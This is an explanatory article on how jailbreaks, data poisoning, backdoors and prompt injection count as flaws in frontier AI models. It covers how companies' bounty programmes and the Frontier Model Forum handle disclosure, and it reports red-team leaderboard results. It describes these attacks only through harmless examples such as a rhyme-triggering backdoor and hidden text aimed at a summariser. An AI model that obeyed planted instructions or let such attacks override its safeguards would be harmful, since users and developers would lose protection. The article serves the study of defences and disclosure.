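# Jailbreaks and data poisoning as vulnerabilities in frontier AI models, and how developers share them

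## Frontier models, their safeguards and how software flaws are handled

Jailbreaks and data poisoning can make an artificial intelligence (AI) model behave in ways its developer did not intend. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a finished model that makes its safeguards fail. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Both matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time, because a more capable model can do more harm if misused. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Its members exchange information about such flaws through the forum.

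Companies, outside researchers and governments disagree about who should be told of a newly found flaw, and how soon. They borrow most of their terms from ordinary software security, where the people who find flaws and those who fix them have developed a routine for handling them over several decades.

### How developers make a frontier model

Developers build a language model in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes them. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) by working through an enormous body of text, much of it from the open web. The paper cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, may need 11 trillion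 tokens for efficient training, which is more than any team of people could read. The resulting base model has a wide range of abilities and tendencies, some of which its developer does not want.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less data, of much higher quality. People write example answers to sample requests, and the base model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers use its scores to train the main model to give answers that people would rate highly. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review, notes that these later stages, known as post-training, account for a growing part of recent gains in capability. A model also learns most of its refusal behaviour during post-training.

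After training a model, the developer either hosts it and sells access, or publishes its weights (parameters) for anyone to download and run.

### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. One such measure is refusal training, which happens in the later stages of training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or give it a higher score for refusing. This changes how the model tends to use its knowledge but does not reliably erase that knowledge. It also covers only the ways of asking that the developer thought to include, and others similar enough to them.

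The other safeguards are added around the finished model. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs and block what they judge dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers read prompts and answers. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that watch the model's internal signals while it composes an answer and can cut the answer off or stop the model from using a tool. Developers also monitor use over time by checking records for signs of abuse, and they can close accounts. Access limits restrict who may use a model and what the model may touch. According to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI shared Claude Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber, two models with strong skills in finding software flaws, with vetted security researchers. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files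 can also bar it from the payroll or require a person to approve each payment.

Refusal training is the only safeguard contained in a model's weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The international review found that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

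### Attacks in training and attacks in use

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on the training stage, which include data poisoning, from attacks on a model in use. For example, if someone posts on dozens of hobby sites that an invented cheese has won a national prize, a model trained on those pages may later recommend the cheese. Poisoned data can enter through the web text used for pre-training, or through the examples and ratings that developers collect from large numbers of people for fine-tuning.

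A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model might answer gardening questions sensibly but reply in rhyme whenever a question contains the word "marmalade". Testers who never type that word won't discover the backdoor.

A jailbreak is an attack by a user on a model already in use. For example, a developer might train a homework tutor to give hints but never whole solutions. A pupil has jailbroken the tutor if they get a whole solution by disguising the request as one for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud to the class.

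In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. They hide instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to summarise a page of train times that contains a line, invisible to human readers, telling AI systems to praise the station café. The summary then praises the café. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. They also use "prompt injection" for cases where a user overrides the application designer's instructions, and they call the hidden-text kind "indirect".

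Data poisoning and jailbreaks can overlap, although one happens during training and the other during use. An attacker can prepare a jailbreak during training by planting a backdoor whose trigger switches off the model's refusals. The harm from the same type of attack also depends on the system it targets. A jailbroken chatbot may produce a paragraph of information available in any library, while the same technique used on an agent with access to customer records could expose those records.

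### How ordinary software flaws are handled

In software, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to do something the system should not allow, such as reading another person's data. Three reference schemes help people discuss vulnerabilities, and their abbreviations are easy to confuse.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same one. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, in software that encrypts web traffic, is CVE-2014-0160. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs the programme, funded largely by the US Department of Homeland Security. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a list of types of mistake. Heartbleed belongs under CWE-126, "buffer over-read", in which a program reads past the end of the memory it should be reading.

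The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions. An attacker could exploit Heartbleed over the internet, without an account or any action by a user, and could read confidential data but not alter it. Under CVSS version 3.1, those answers give a score of 7.5, which is "high" but below "critical". The base score does not reflect how many servers run the faulty software.

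NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds descriptions, scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries, but it has fallen behind. CVE submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but in April 2026 it stopped trying to cover every entry. Help Net Security reports that it now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software used by the US federal government, and critical software such as operating systems and browsers. The CVE total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026), compared with 48,171 for 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

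Much of the rise comes from AI tools that search code for flaws, and software makers do a good part of the searching themselves. One recent update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, against 11 in the equivalent update a year before, and Google's own staff had reported 401 of them, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Attackers exploit only a small fraction of the recorded flaws. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). That was already more than the 127 in all of 2025, but 10,740 new flaws became public in August alone. Abdullahi therefore advises security teams to look beyond severity scores, to evidence of exploitation and to what a flaw exposes in their own organisation.

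Someone who finds a software flaw can report it, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. Software makers encourage reporting with bug bounties, which pay finders who report privately, and safe harbours, which are written promises not to take legal action against research done in good faith and within stated rules. Safe harbours matter because probing someone else's system can break computer-crime law. CyberScoop notes that the US Justice Department has issued legal guidelines for organisations that want to set up a reporting programme.

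People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the affected makers privately and give them a limited time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. This period of secrecy is called the embargo. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to prepare a channel for reports, a private place to write the patch, a contact who can issue a CVE number and a list of parties who will get advance notice. Deadlines vary. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, began in 2014 with a strict limit of 90 days.

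When many vendors share the same faulty code, someone who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, and a coordinator can help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which by its own account has handled vulnerabilities since 1988. Its manual, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), describes the practice. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* gives the guiding aim as letting defenders act without giving attackers an advantage. An embargo serves that aim only as long as nobody leaks the details, and CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with each additional party and each extension.

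### Heartbleed, from discovery to patch

OpenSSL is a free code library that a large share of web servers use to encrypt their connections. Its heartbeat function lets one computer check that another is still there by sending a short message and stating its length. The other computer then returns the message. The code did not check whether the stated length was correct. If it was longer than the actual message, the server filled the difference with whatever lay next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption keys. A German graduate student, one of the project's unpaid volunteers, made the mistake in 2011, and a British consultant approved the update, according to *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014).

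*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs what followed. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told OpenSSL's core team, which was responsible for the code, on 1 April. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had received a private warning and patched the day before.

Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, then found the same flaw independently. Durumeric and colleagues date this to 2 April, but *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014) dates it to the morning of 3 April. Codenomicon reported the flaw that afternoon to Finland's national cyber security centre, where Eronen worked. The centre spent several days reproducing the flaw and preparing to coordinate a response. It asked CERT/CC for a CVE number for "a critical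 issue in OpenSSL" without giving details.

OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April, according to a timeline that a Debian developer compiled and that Danen (2014), of Red Hat, annotated in the same mailing-list discussion. The Finnish report reached OpenSSL on 7 April. Once the team knew that two groups had found the flaw independently, it released the corrected version that day. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report during an embargo among the standard difficulties.

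The early release caught many makers unprepared. Red Hat, Debian and a few other operating system distributors had less than a day's notice, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none. Danen added that OpenSSL had not told Cloudflare and that it was unclear who had. The Debian developer complained that well-connected organisations had known for some time and that nobody had tried to coordinate until the last day.

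The fix was a single check that discards any heartbeat message whose stated length exceeds its real one, but installing it on the world's servers took longer. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 per cent of encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. Two days after disclosure the figure was 11 per cent, and almost two months later it was still 3 per cent. They found no attacks before disclosure in traffic records from four sites, but attempts began within 24 hours of it and eventually came from almost 700 sources. They also notified the operators of servers that remained vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been notified with those who had not. Notification raised the rate of patching by 47 per cent.

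### A place in the code, and a patch that works

Despite the confusion over who knew what, Heartbleed suited the system for handling software flaws because it had a definite location. It was in one function of OpenSSL, from version 1.0.1 up to the corrected release, and similar libraries such as GnuTLS did not have it. A CVE entry could therefore list the affected products, and a harmless test message could show whether a server was vulnerable. A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because the unwanted answer comes from the same billions of parameters that produce the wanted ones. The answer also may not appear every time. Kumari notes that a prompt that fails once may succeed after repetition or a small change.

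The patch also removed the flaw, so once an operator had installed it, the attack stopped working on that server, however the attacker varied the message. Operators still had to replace any keys that had already leaked. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model further or add a classifier, but this usually only lowers the jailbreak's success rate. In Anthropic's own test of its classifiers on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Deleting a poisoned web page does not change a model already trained on it. The sure way to remove the page's influence is to train the model again without it, either from the beginning or from a copy saved before the model was trained on the page.

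## Three views of what counts as an exploitable flaw

Companies disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, because no faulty line of code causes it and usually no patch removes it. On the broad view, a vulnerability is any weakness that someone can exploit to compromise a model. On the narrow view, it must let someone breach a security boundary, such as the one that keeps users out of each other's accounts, and a harmful answer is a content or policy problem. On the third view, which is based on consequences, a jailbreak matters to the extent that it gives an attacker something they didn't already have. Some companies hold more than one of these views, depending on whether they are deciding what to tell a competitor, what to pay for or what to fix first.

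### The broad view

In March 2025 the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share three categories of information: flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes flaws as "vulnerabilities, weaknesses or exploitable flaws" that "may compromise the safety, security, or intended functionality of frontier AI models". Its examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs (inputs built to make a model err), data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards.

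Most of the words in this definition broaden it. "Vulnerabilities" and "weaknesses" cover both single flaws and general types of mistake, which software security lists separately as CVEs and CWEs. The word "may" means that the definition includes flaws that have not yet done any harm, and the "or" means that a flaw need only affect safety, security or intended functionality, not all three. Explaining how to make a nerve agent is a safety failure, and leaking another customer's files is a security failure. "Intended functionality" is the broadest term, since it covers even a homework tutor that gives out whole solutions, which endangers nobody.

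A flaw is "exploitable" only if someone can turn it to their advantage, so a model's poor arithmetic is a defect but not necessarily an exploitable flaw. The word "frontier" excludes older and weaker models.

The Forum's examples, jailbreaks and data poisoning, fit the definition loosely because they are attacks, while the flaw is whatever lets an attack work. If a developer trained a model to refuse only in English, an attacker could exploit that flaw in its training by writing a request in Welsh. Twenty reported prompts may therefore exploit a single flaw.

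In the Forum's scheme, the category of threats covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including the people responsible, their routes of attack and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously. If a criminal gang uses a role-play prompt to make a model write ransomware, the prompt counts as a flaw, the gang and its accounts as threats, and the model's ability to write working ransomware as a capability of concern. The developer can strengthen the safeguard and close the accounts, but it may want to keep the model's programming skill and restrict who can use it. Flaws and threats overlap, though, because a jailbreak is also a route of attack.

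The best argument for the broad view is that safeguards are often the only thing preventing a user from getting dangerous help, so a technique that defeats them removes a real protection. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help designing explosives and planning attacks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

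Some bounty programmes apply the broad view. 0DIN's *Program Scope* counts a model's guardrails among its security boundaries and offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing them, compared with $15,000 for extracting a model's weights. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques for reliably getting answers that violate its policies, whatever the question. The jailbreaks must also get past the company's classifiers, so the programme covers much less than the Forum's definition.

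### The narrow view

In October 2023, Google published a table showing which AI flaws it would pay for (Google, 2023), and the table later appeared in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. The table excludes using a product to generate "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and gives jailbreaks as the example. It covers prompt injections that are invisible to victims and change their accounts. An attacker might use much the same trick in both cases, but only the injection harms another user's account.

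A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for the exclusion. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible. These are mostly reasons why a bounty programme handles jailbreaks badly. Google acknowledged in the same post that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", and planned grants for research on classifying their impact and recognising duplicates.

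Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI programme in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people with content concerns to each product's feedback function. It records details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google considers a vulnerability reward programme the wrong format for such concerns, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google pays the programme's top reward, $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product. Google has also said that fixing content issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

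Meta sets a similar limit without naming jailbreaks. It asks for reports that show "integral privacy or security issues" in its language models, such as a way to extract training data, and notes that many software bugs are not security issues. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded the limits at Google and Meta in July 2025, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found them still in place in August 2026.

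SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has one address for jailbreaks and prompt injections, which go to its AI safety team, and another for its paid programme, which covers only product security. Reports to that programme must demonstrate a security impact. The company rejects "highly speculative reports about theoretical damage" and flaws that affect none of its users or employees, such as those that people can use only against themselves.

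Another argument for the narrow view is that model safety issues are hard to fix directly. An AI developer's rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd exclude them because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A bounty works best when an engineer can reproduce the fault, correct it and close the report. Google found that reproducing faults is difficult too. When a reported fault does not appear, its staff cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the fault occurs only once in a hundred attempts.

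A company can offer bounties for safety risks as well as security flaws and still exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hidden text that hijacks a victim's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI periodically invites researchers to private programmes on particular harms, such as biological risks.

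### The view by consequence

Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident's severity by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or an automated action, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as saying that a jailbreak by itself narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do, but does not give the attacker access to another user's data. Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* therefore rates indirect prompt injection as the greater risk.

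Microsoft comes close to the narrow view when it decides what to pay for. Its bounty rules for Copilot, its AI assistant, exclude attacks that "generate content that is shown only to the attacker". But an answer that only the attacker sees can still be dangerous if it helps them harm someone outside the system.

In July 2026 Anthropic proposed directly measuring how much a jailbreak that unlocks hacking skills helps an attacker. Its main test is capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available to them. If the gain is zero, Anthropic stops grading the finding and treats it as informational.

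Anthropic illustrates the test with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would add nothing today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Judging a flaw by its consequences makes particular sense when safeguards deliberately block more than they need to. Anthropic set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Someone who gets past those classifiers may therefore get only harmless help. A jailbreak of Fable 5 alarmed the US government enough to restrict the model, but Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor because weaker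 models could find the same security holes.

The Forum made capability gain the most important factor in the rating framework it released in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. The gain is zero if the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum adds that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that developers should still handle it under their usual policies. Its members can therefore count every jailbreak as a flaw and give priority to those that help attackers most.

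Capability gain is harder to apply than a rule about whose account an attack affects, because it requires knowing what attackers can already do, which changes with each new model or tool. The Anthropic and Forum frameworks also cover only hacking. They measure what the user of a jailbreak gains, so they are of little use to a developer assessing poisoned data that makes a model act against its own users.

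### Three test cases

The table shows how each view classifies a system prompt that a model reveals, a jailbreak that yields only public information, and a backdoor that never fires. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages, such as telling an airline's chatbot to discuss only flights.

| Case | Broad view | Narrow view | View by consequence |
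|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed system prompt | A flaw if the developer meant it to stay secret | A vulnerability if it contains sensitive information | Matters if its contents help an attacker |
| Jailbreak that yields only public information | A flaw | Not a vulnerability | No capability gain, so low priority |
| Backdoor that never fires | A flaw, if potential harm is enough | A vulnerability if it could affect a victim's account or data | Depends on whether potential harm counts |

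Companies appear to disagree about whether leaking a system prompt is a security vulnerability, but much of the difference depends on what the prompt contains. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* lists such leaks as security vulnerabilities, while Anthropic does not try to prevent Claude from revealing its system prompt and publishes the text itself. Google accepts a report only when the prompt contains sensitive information. Leaking a password is a problem on all three views, while leaking text that is already public compromises nothing.

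The views differ more on jailbreaks that yield only public information. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to pick a lock, but a user gets the explanation, which is also in a library book, by asking for it as a poem. Under the broad view, this is an exploitable flaw because the safeguard failed. But Google excludes answers to harmful questions when those answers are already online, and OpenAI excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine. So companies that take the narrow view also use a simple form of the capability-gain test.

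That test can miss a powerful technique if the answer it produced is harmless. A careful researcher might ask about the lock to avoid producing anything dangerous, even though the same poem would also have worked on a request about nerve agents. Anthropic does grade a jailbreak on how many different tasks it unlocks, but only if the capability gain is above zero. The grade can therefore depend on how many other requests somebody tries before assigning it.

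The backdoor causes no harm if its trigger never appears, but the developer who finds it cannot know in advance whether that will happen. The Forum's broad definition covers a dormant backdoor because it uses the word "may". NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Forum, instead refers to "exploitable flaws that compromise". Read literally, that phrase would exclude a backdoor until it was triggered, although the slides give data poisoning as an example.

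Google accepts reports of a backdoor that an attacker can reliably trigger in one of its own models, but only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data. A backdoor in an agent that manages someone's email could qualify, but one that only made a chatbot answer in rhyme would not. People who define a flaw by its consequences can't clearly classify a backdoor until they decide whether potential consequences count. They do count in ordinary software security, where Heartbleed was considered a vulnerability before anyone was known to have exploited it.

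### Where the disagreement is about words

Google calls a jailbreak a content issue and the Forum calls it a flaw, but they disagree mostly about wording. Google is a founding member of the Forum, and it accepts that jailbreaks do harm and that its own staff should reduce them. Microsoft makes the same distinction in practice. When it discovered Skeleton Key, a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, it told the other companies before publishing the details, although its bounty rules that year excluded attacks whose output only the attacker sees.

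The disagreement over public information is more substantive because it concerns whether the developer has to do anything. Under the broad view, the developer should repair the safeguard, while under the consequence-based view it can reasonably spend the time on a jailbreak that gives attackers more help. The dormant backdoor raises the similar question of whether a developer must pay for retraining before anyone has been harmed.

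Classification also affects what a developer owes the person who reports a jailbreak. Google's bounty programme offers researchers a reward and a coordinated process for publication, but for jailbreaks Google recommends its feedback function. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried that function and received no acknowledgement. They could not track the report, and the form had space for a single bad answer but not for the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave add that testing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbour may not protect the tester if the company excludes jailbreaks from its security programme.

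## The case for confidential exchange among developers

A developer that finds a jailbreak can contact its counterparts at other companies, while an outside researcher who reports one may hear nothing back. Supporters of confidential exchange want developers to routinely tell one another about flaws, quickly and in detail, without sharing the details with anyone else.

### Private briefings before 2025

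Some developers warned each other about jailbreaks before any formal arrangement existed. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, which Anthropic published on 2 April 2024, describes a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on those of other companies. It reports that Anthropic had already briefed other AI developers and introduced mitigations on its own systems. Microsoft likewise told other providers about a jailbreak called Skeleton Key before making it public in June 2024.

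Both companies followed the usual order of coordinated disclosure, but each decided for itself whom to warn and how much notice to give. A small developer whose model had the same weakness could easily have received no warning.

The Frontier Model Forum then began to act as a go-between, helping its members notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, its staff worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and what legal protection they would need.

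### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025, the Forum announced the resulting voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and capabilities of concern. The six companies in the exchange are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum defines a flaw broadly, but it wants the exchange to deal with a much smaller set of dangers, naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber attacks. A jailbreak of a homework tutor fits the definition but does not belong in a channel meant for risks to national security and public safety.

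The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Forum's issue brief of May 2026, lists nine permitted uses. The table groups them by purpose and gives an example of each.

| Purpose | Permitted uses | What a developer might do with a reported jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing its own models | Safeguards; safe development of models; vulnerability assessments | Check whether its model has the same weakness, then write training examples that teach the model to refuse |
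| Detecting attackers | Threat detection and security; monitoring and detection systems | Search its records for accounts that have tried the technique |
| Testing and research | Model evaluations; safety research | Add the technique to the attacks it runs on each new model |
| Planning | Incident response; safety guidance development | Decide in advance who will act if someone uses the technique in an attack |

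Most of the nine include an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". A developer that receives a competitor's collection of jailbreaks therefore can't use it to improve its own model's general abilities, or quote it in advertising to show how easily the competitor's model breaks. The limit protects the sender's intellectual property, since a detailed report may reveal how the sender's classifiers work. It also helps keep the exchange away from matters on which the companies compete.

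Some uses would be hard to classify. Training data that closes a safety gap can also teach a model to stop refusing harmless requests, which makes it a better product. The Forum has not published the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell who would rule on such a case or what would happen to a member that broke the limits.

### One report, step by step

Suppose testers at one member company find a role-play prompt that makes its model give detailed help with a biological weapon. The company first decides whether to tell the other members. The Forum has not announced a severity level above which members must share, or a deadline for sharing. It is taking comments on a draft rating scale for jailbreaks until 21 December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That scale would not settle this case because it covers only hacking.

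Members can share "information and artifacts" related to jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. When preparing its material, the company could therefore include the prompt itself with a set of variants, which engineers elsewhere could try the same day. A written summary would be safer if it leaked, but the recipients would have to rediscover the attack before they could test for it.

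The report goes to the other members over what the Forum calls a secure and confidential channel, and is intended for the teams who build technical defences. The Forum has not explained whether its own staff check reports and merge duplicates, whether every member receives every report, or whether a sender can remain anonymous.

A recipient can now run the prompts against its own models. If they work, it may retrain the models, adjust its classifiers and look for past use of the technique. It is free to do all of this, but the Forum has described no duty to do any of it or to tell the sender whether the prompts worked.

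The Forum also has not described an embargo or said when, if ever, the finder may publish. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the publication date pushes slow companies to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. A wholly private exchange has no such date. Engineers at the other five companies may respond just as quickly out of professional pride or fear of an accident, but nobody outside can check whether they do.

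### What the members have exchanged

By February 2026, according to the Forum's progress update, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a medical student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin acts, so a developer has to decide how much the model should tell them. In May the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

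The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this as of its May brief. It also wants to set up channels with governments and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone collects the answers on a large scale against the wishes of the teacher's owner. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

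The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, described distillation to a congressional subcommittee as a safety problem because the student model acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If the student's developer then releases the weights, anyone can use those capabilities. Distillation is also a commercial problem because rivals can sell the imitation more cheaply. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year.

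The report is the best outside evidence that members use the channel against currently active attackers. It is weaker evidence of how readily they share jailbreaks. A company that helps its competitors identify distillers protects its own sales as well as theirs, but it has less incentive to report a jailbreak of its own model, because doing so admits a weakness and brings no benefit unless the others do the same.

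### Why supporters want a small circle

The Forum's main argument is that sharing depends on trust, and that companies will stop if they expect a report to lead to a regulatory penalty or a lawsuit, or to help a competitor. A developer that sends its competitors a list of prompts that defeat its safeguards needs to know who will read the list and what they may do with it. Six companies that have signed the same terms can give that assurance more easily than a large and changing membership.

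A second benefit is that engineers receive fewer irrelevant reports. The Forum warns that exchanges with vague aims produce a lot of information without context or priority, while the people who most need a particular warning may not get it. Meserole made a similar point to Congress and asked it to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He believes building on trusted relationships will be faster.

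Secrecy also keeps effective attacks away from people who would misuse them. Software makers can usually end an embargo once a patch is ready, but the details of a jailbreak may remain dangerous for longer because developers can seldom block it completely. CERT/CC warns that each additional party makes a leak more likely, and this warning therefore applies even more strongly to a collection of jailbreaks.

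These are good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but not to withhold figures about how the exchange performs. The Forum could publish the number of reports, the share that led to a change in at least one model and how long this typically took, without helping an attacker or identifying a company. Without such figures, the claim of concrete improvements depends on the word of an organisation that the participating companies support.

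### What independent tests suggest

Tests of the finished models give some idea of whether all members have strong safeguards. FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and published the results in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks against each model, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and hacking. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains.

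It found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the search cost more than $14,200. It found 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 per working one, and 448 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58.

Google belongs to the exchange, so membership does not guarantee strong safeguards. The individual techniques were already public and other developers already defended against them, so secrecy was not the obstacle. Google may have needed to put in more effort, set different priorities, or learn how its competitors built their defences. The exchange can help with the last of these, since members also share safety protocols. The test can't show whether Gemini would have done worse without the exchange, and it did not include models from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

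The result for Grok shows the problem with leaving developers out. Its developer, SpaceXAI, is not one of the Forum's six members. A person whom Claude refuses can put the same request to Grok, so the public is less protected than the strongest safeguards would suggest. The Forum's plan to include other frontier companies would address this, but each new member also makes the group less close-knit. Some developers are unlikely to join. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model, and the Forum's members are using the exchange to stop this kind of copying.

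Members can also free-ride by reading everyone else's reports and sending none of their own. Each report takes up the sender's staff time and reveals a weakness, and the Forum has announced no minimum contribution. In a group of six, the others would probably notice a company that never sent anything, and could start withholding their own reports. This pressure weakens as a group grows, so the Forum may need firmer contribution rules if it admits more companies.

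### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Comparing jailbreaks is not such an agreement, but it could lead to one. If a technique exploited a popular feature, the six companies might agree to withdraw the feature together, or to delay new models until all had a fix. Either step might improve safety, but it would also take a choice away from customers, and a regulator could object.

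Distillation is even more sensitive, because the companies are cooperating against rivals who sell cheaper products. Hindustan Times reports that uncertainty about antitrust guidance has limited what the companies share about it. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law and under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. He said clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

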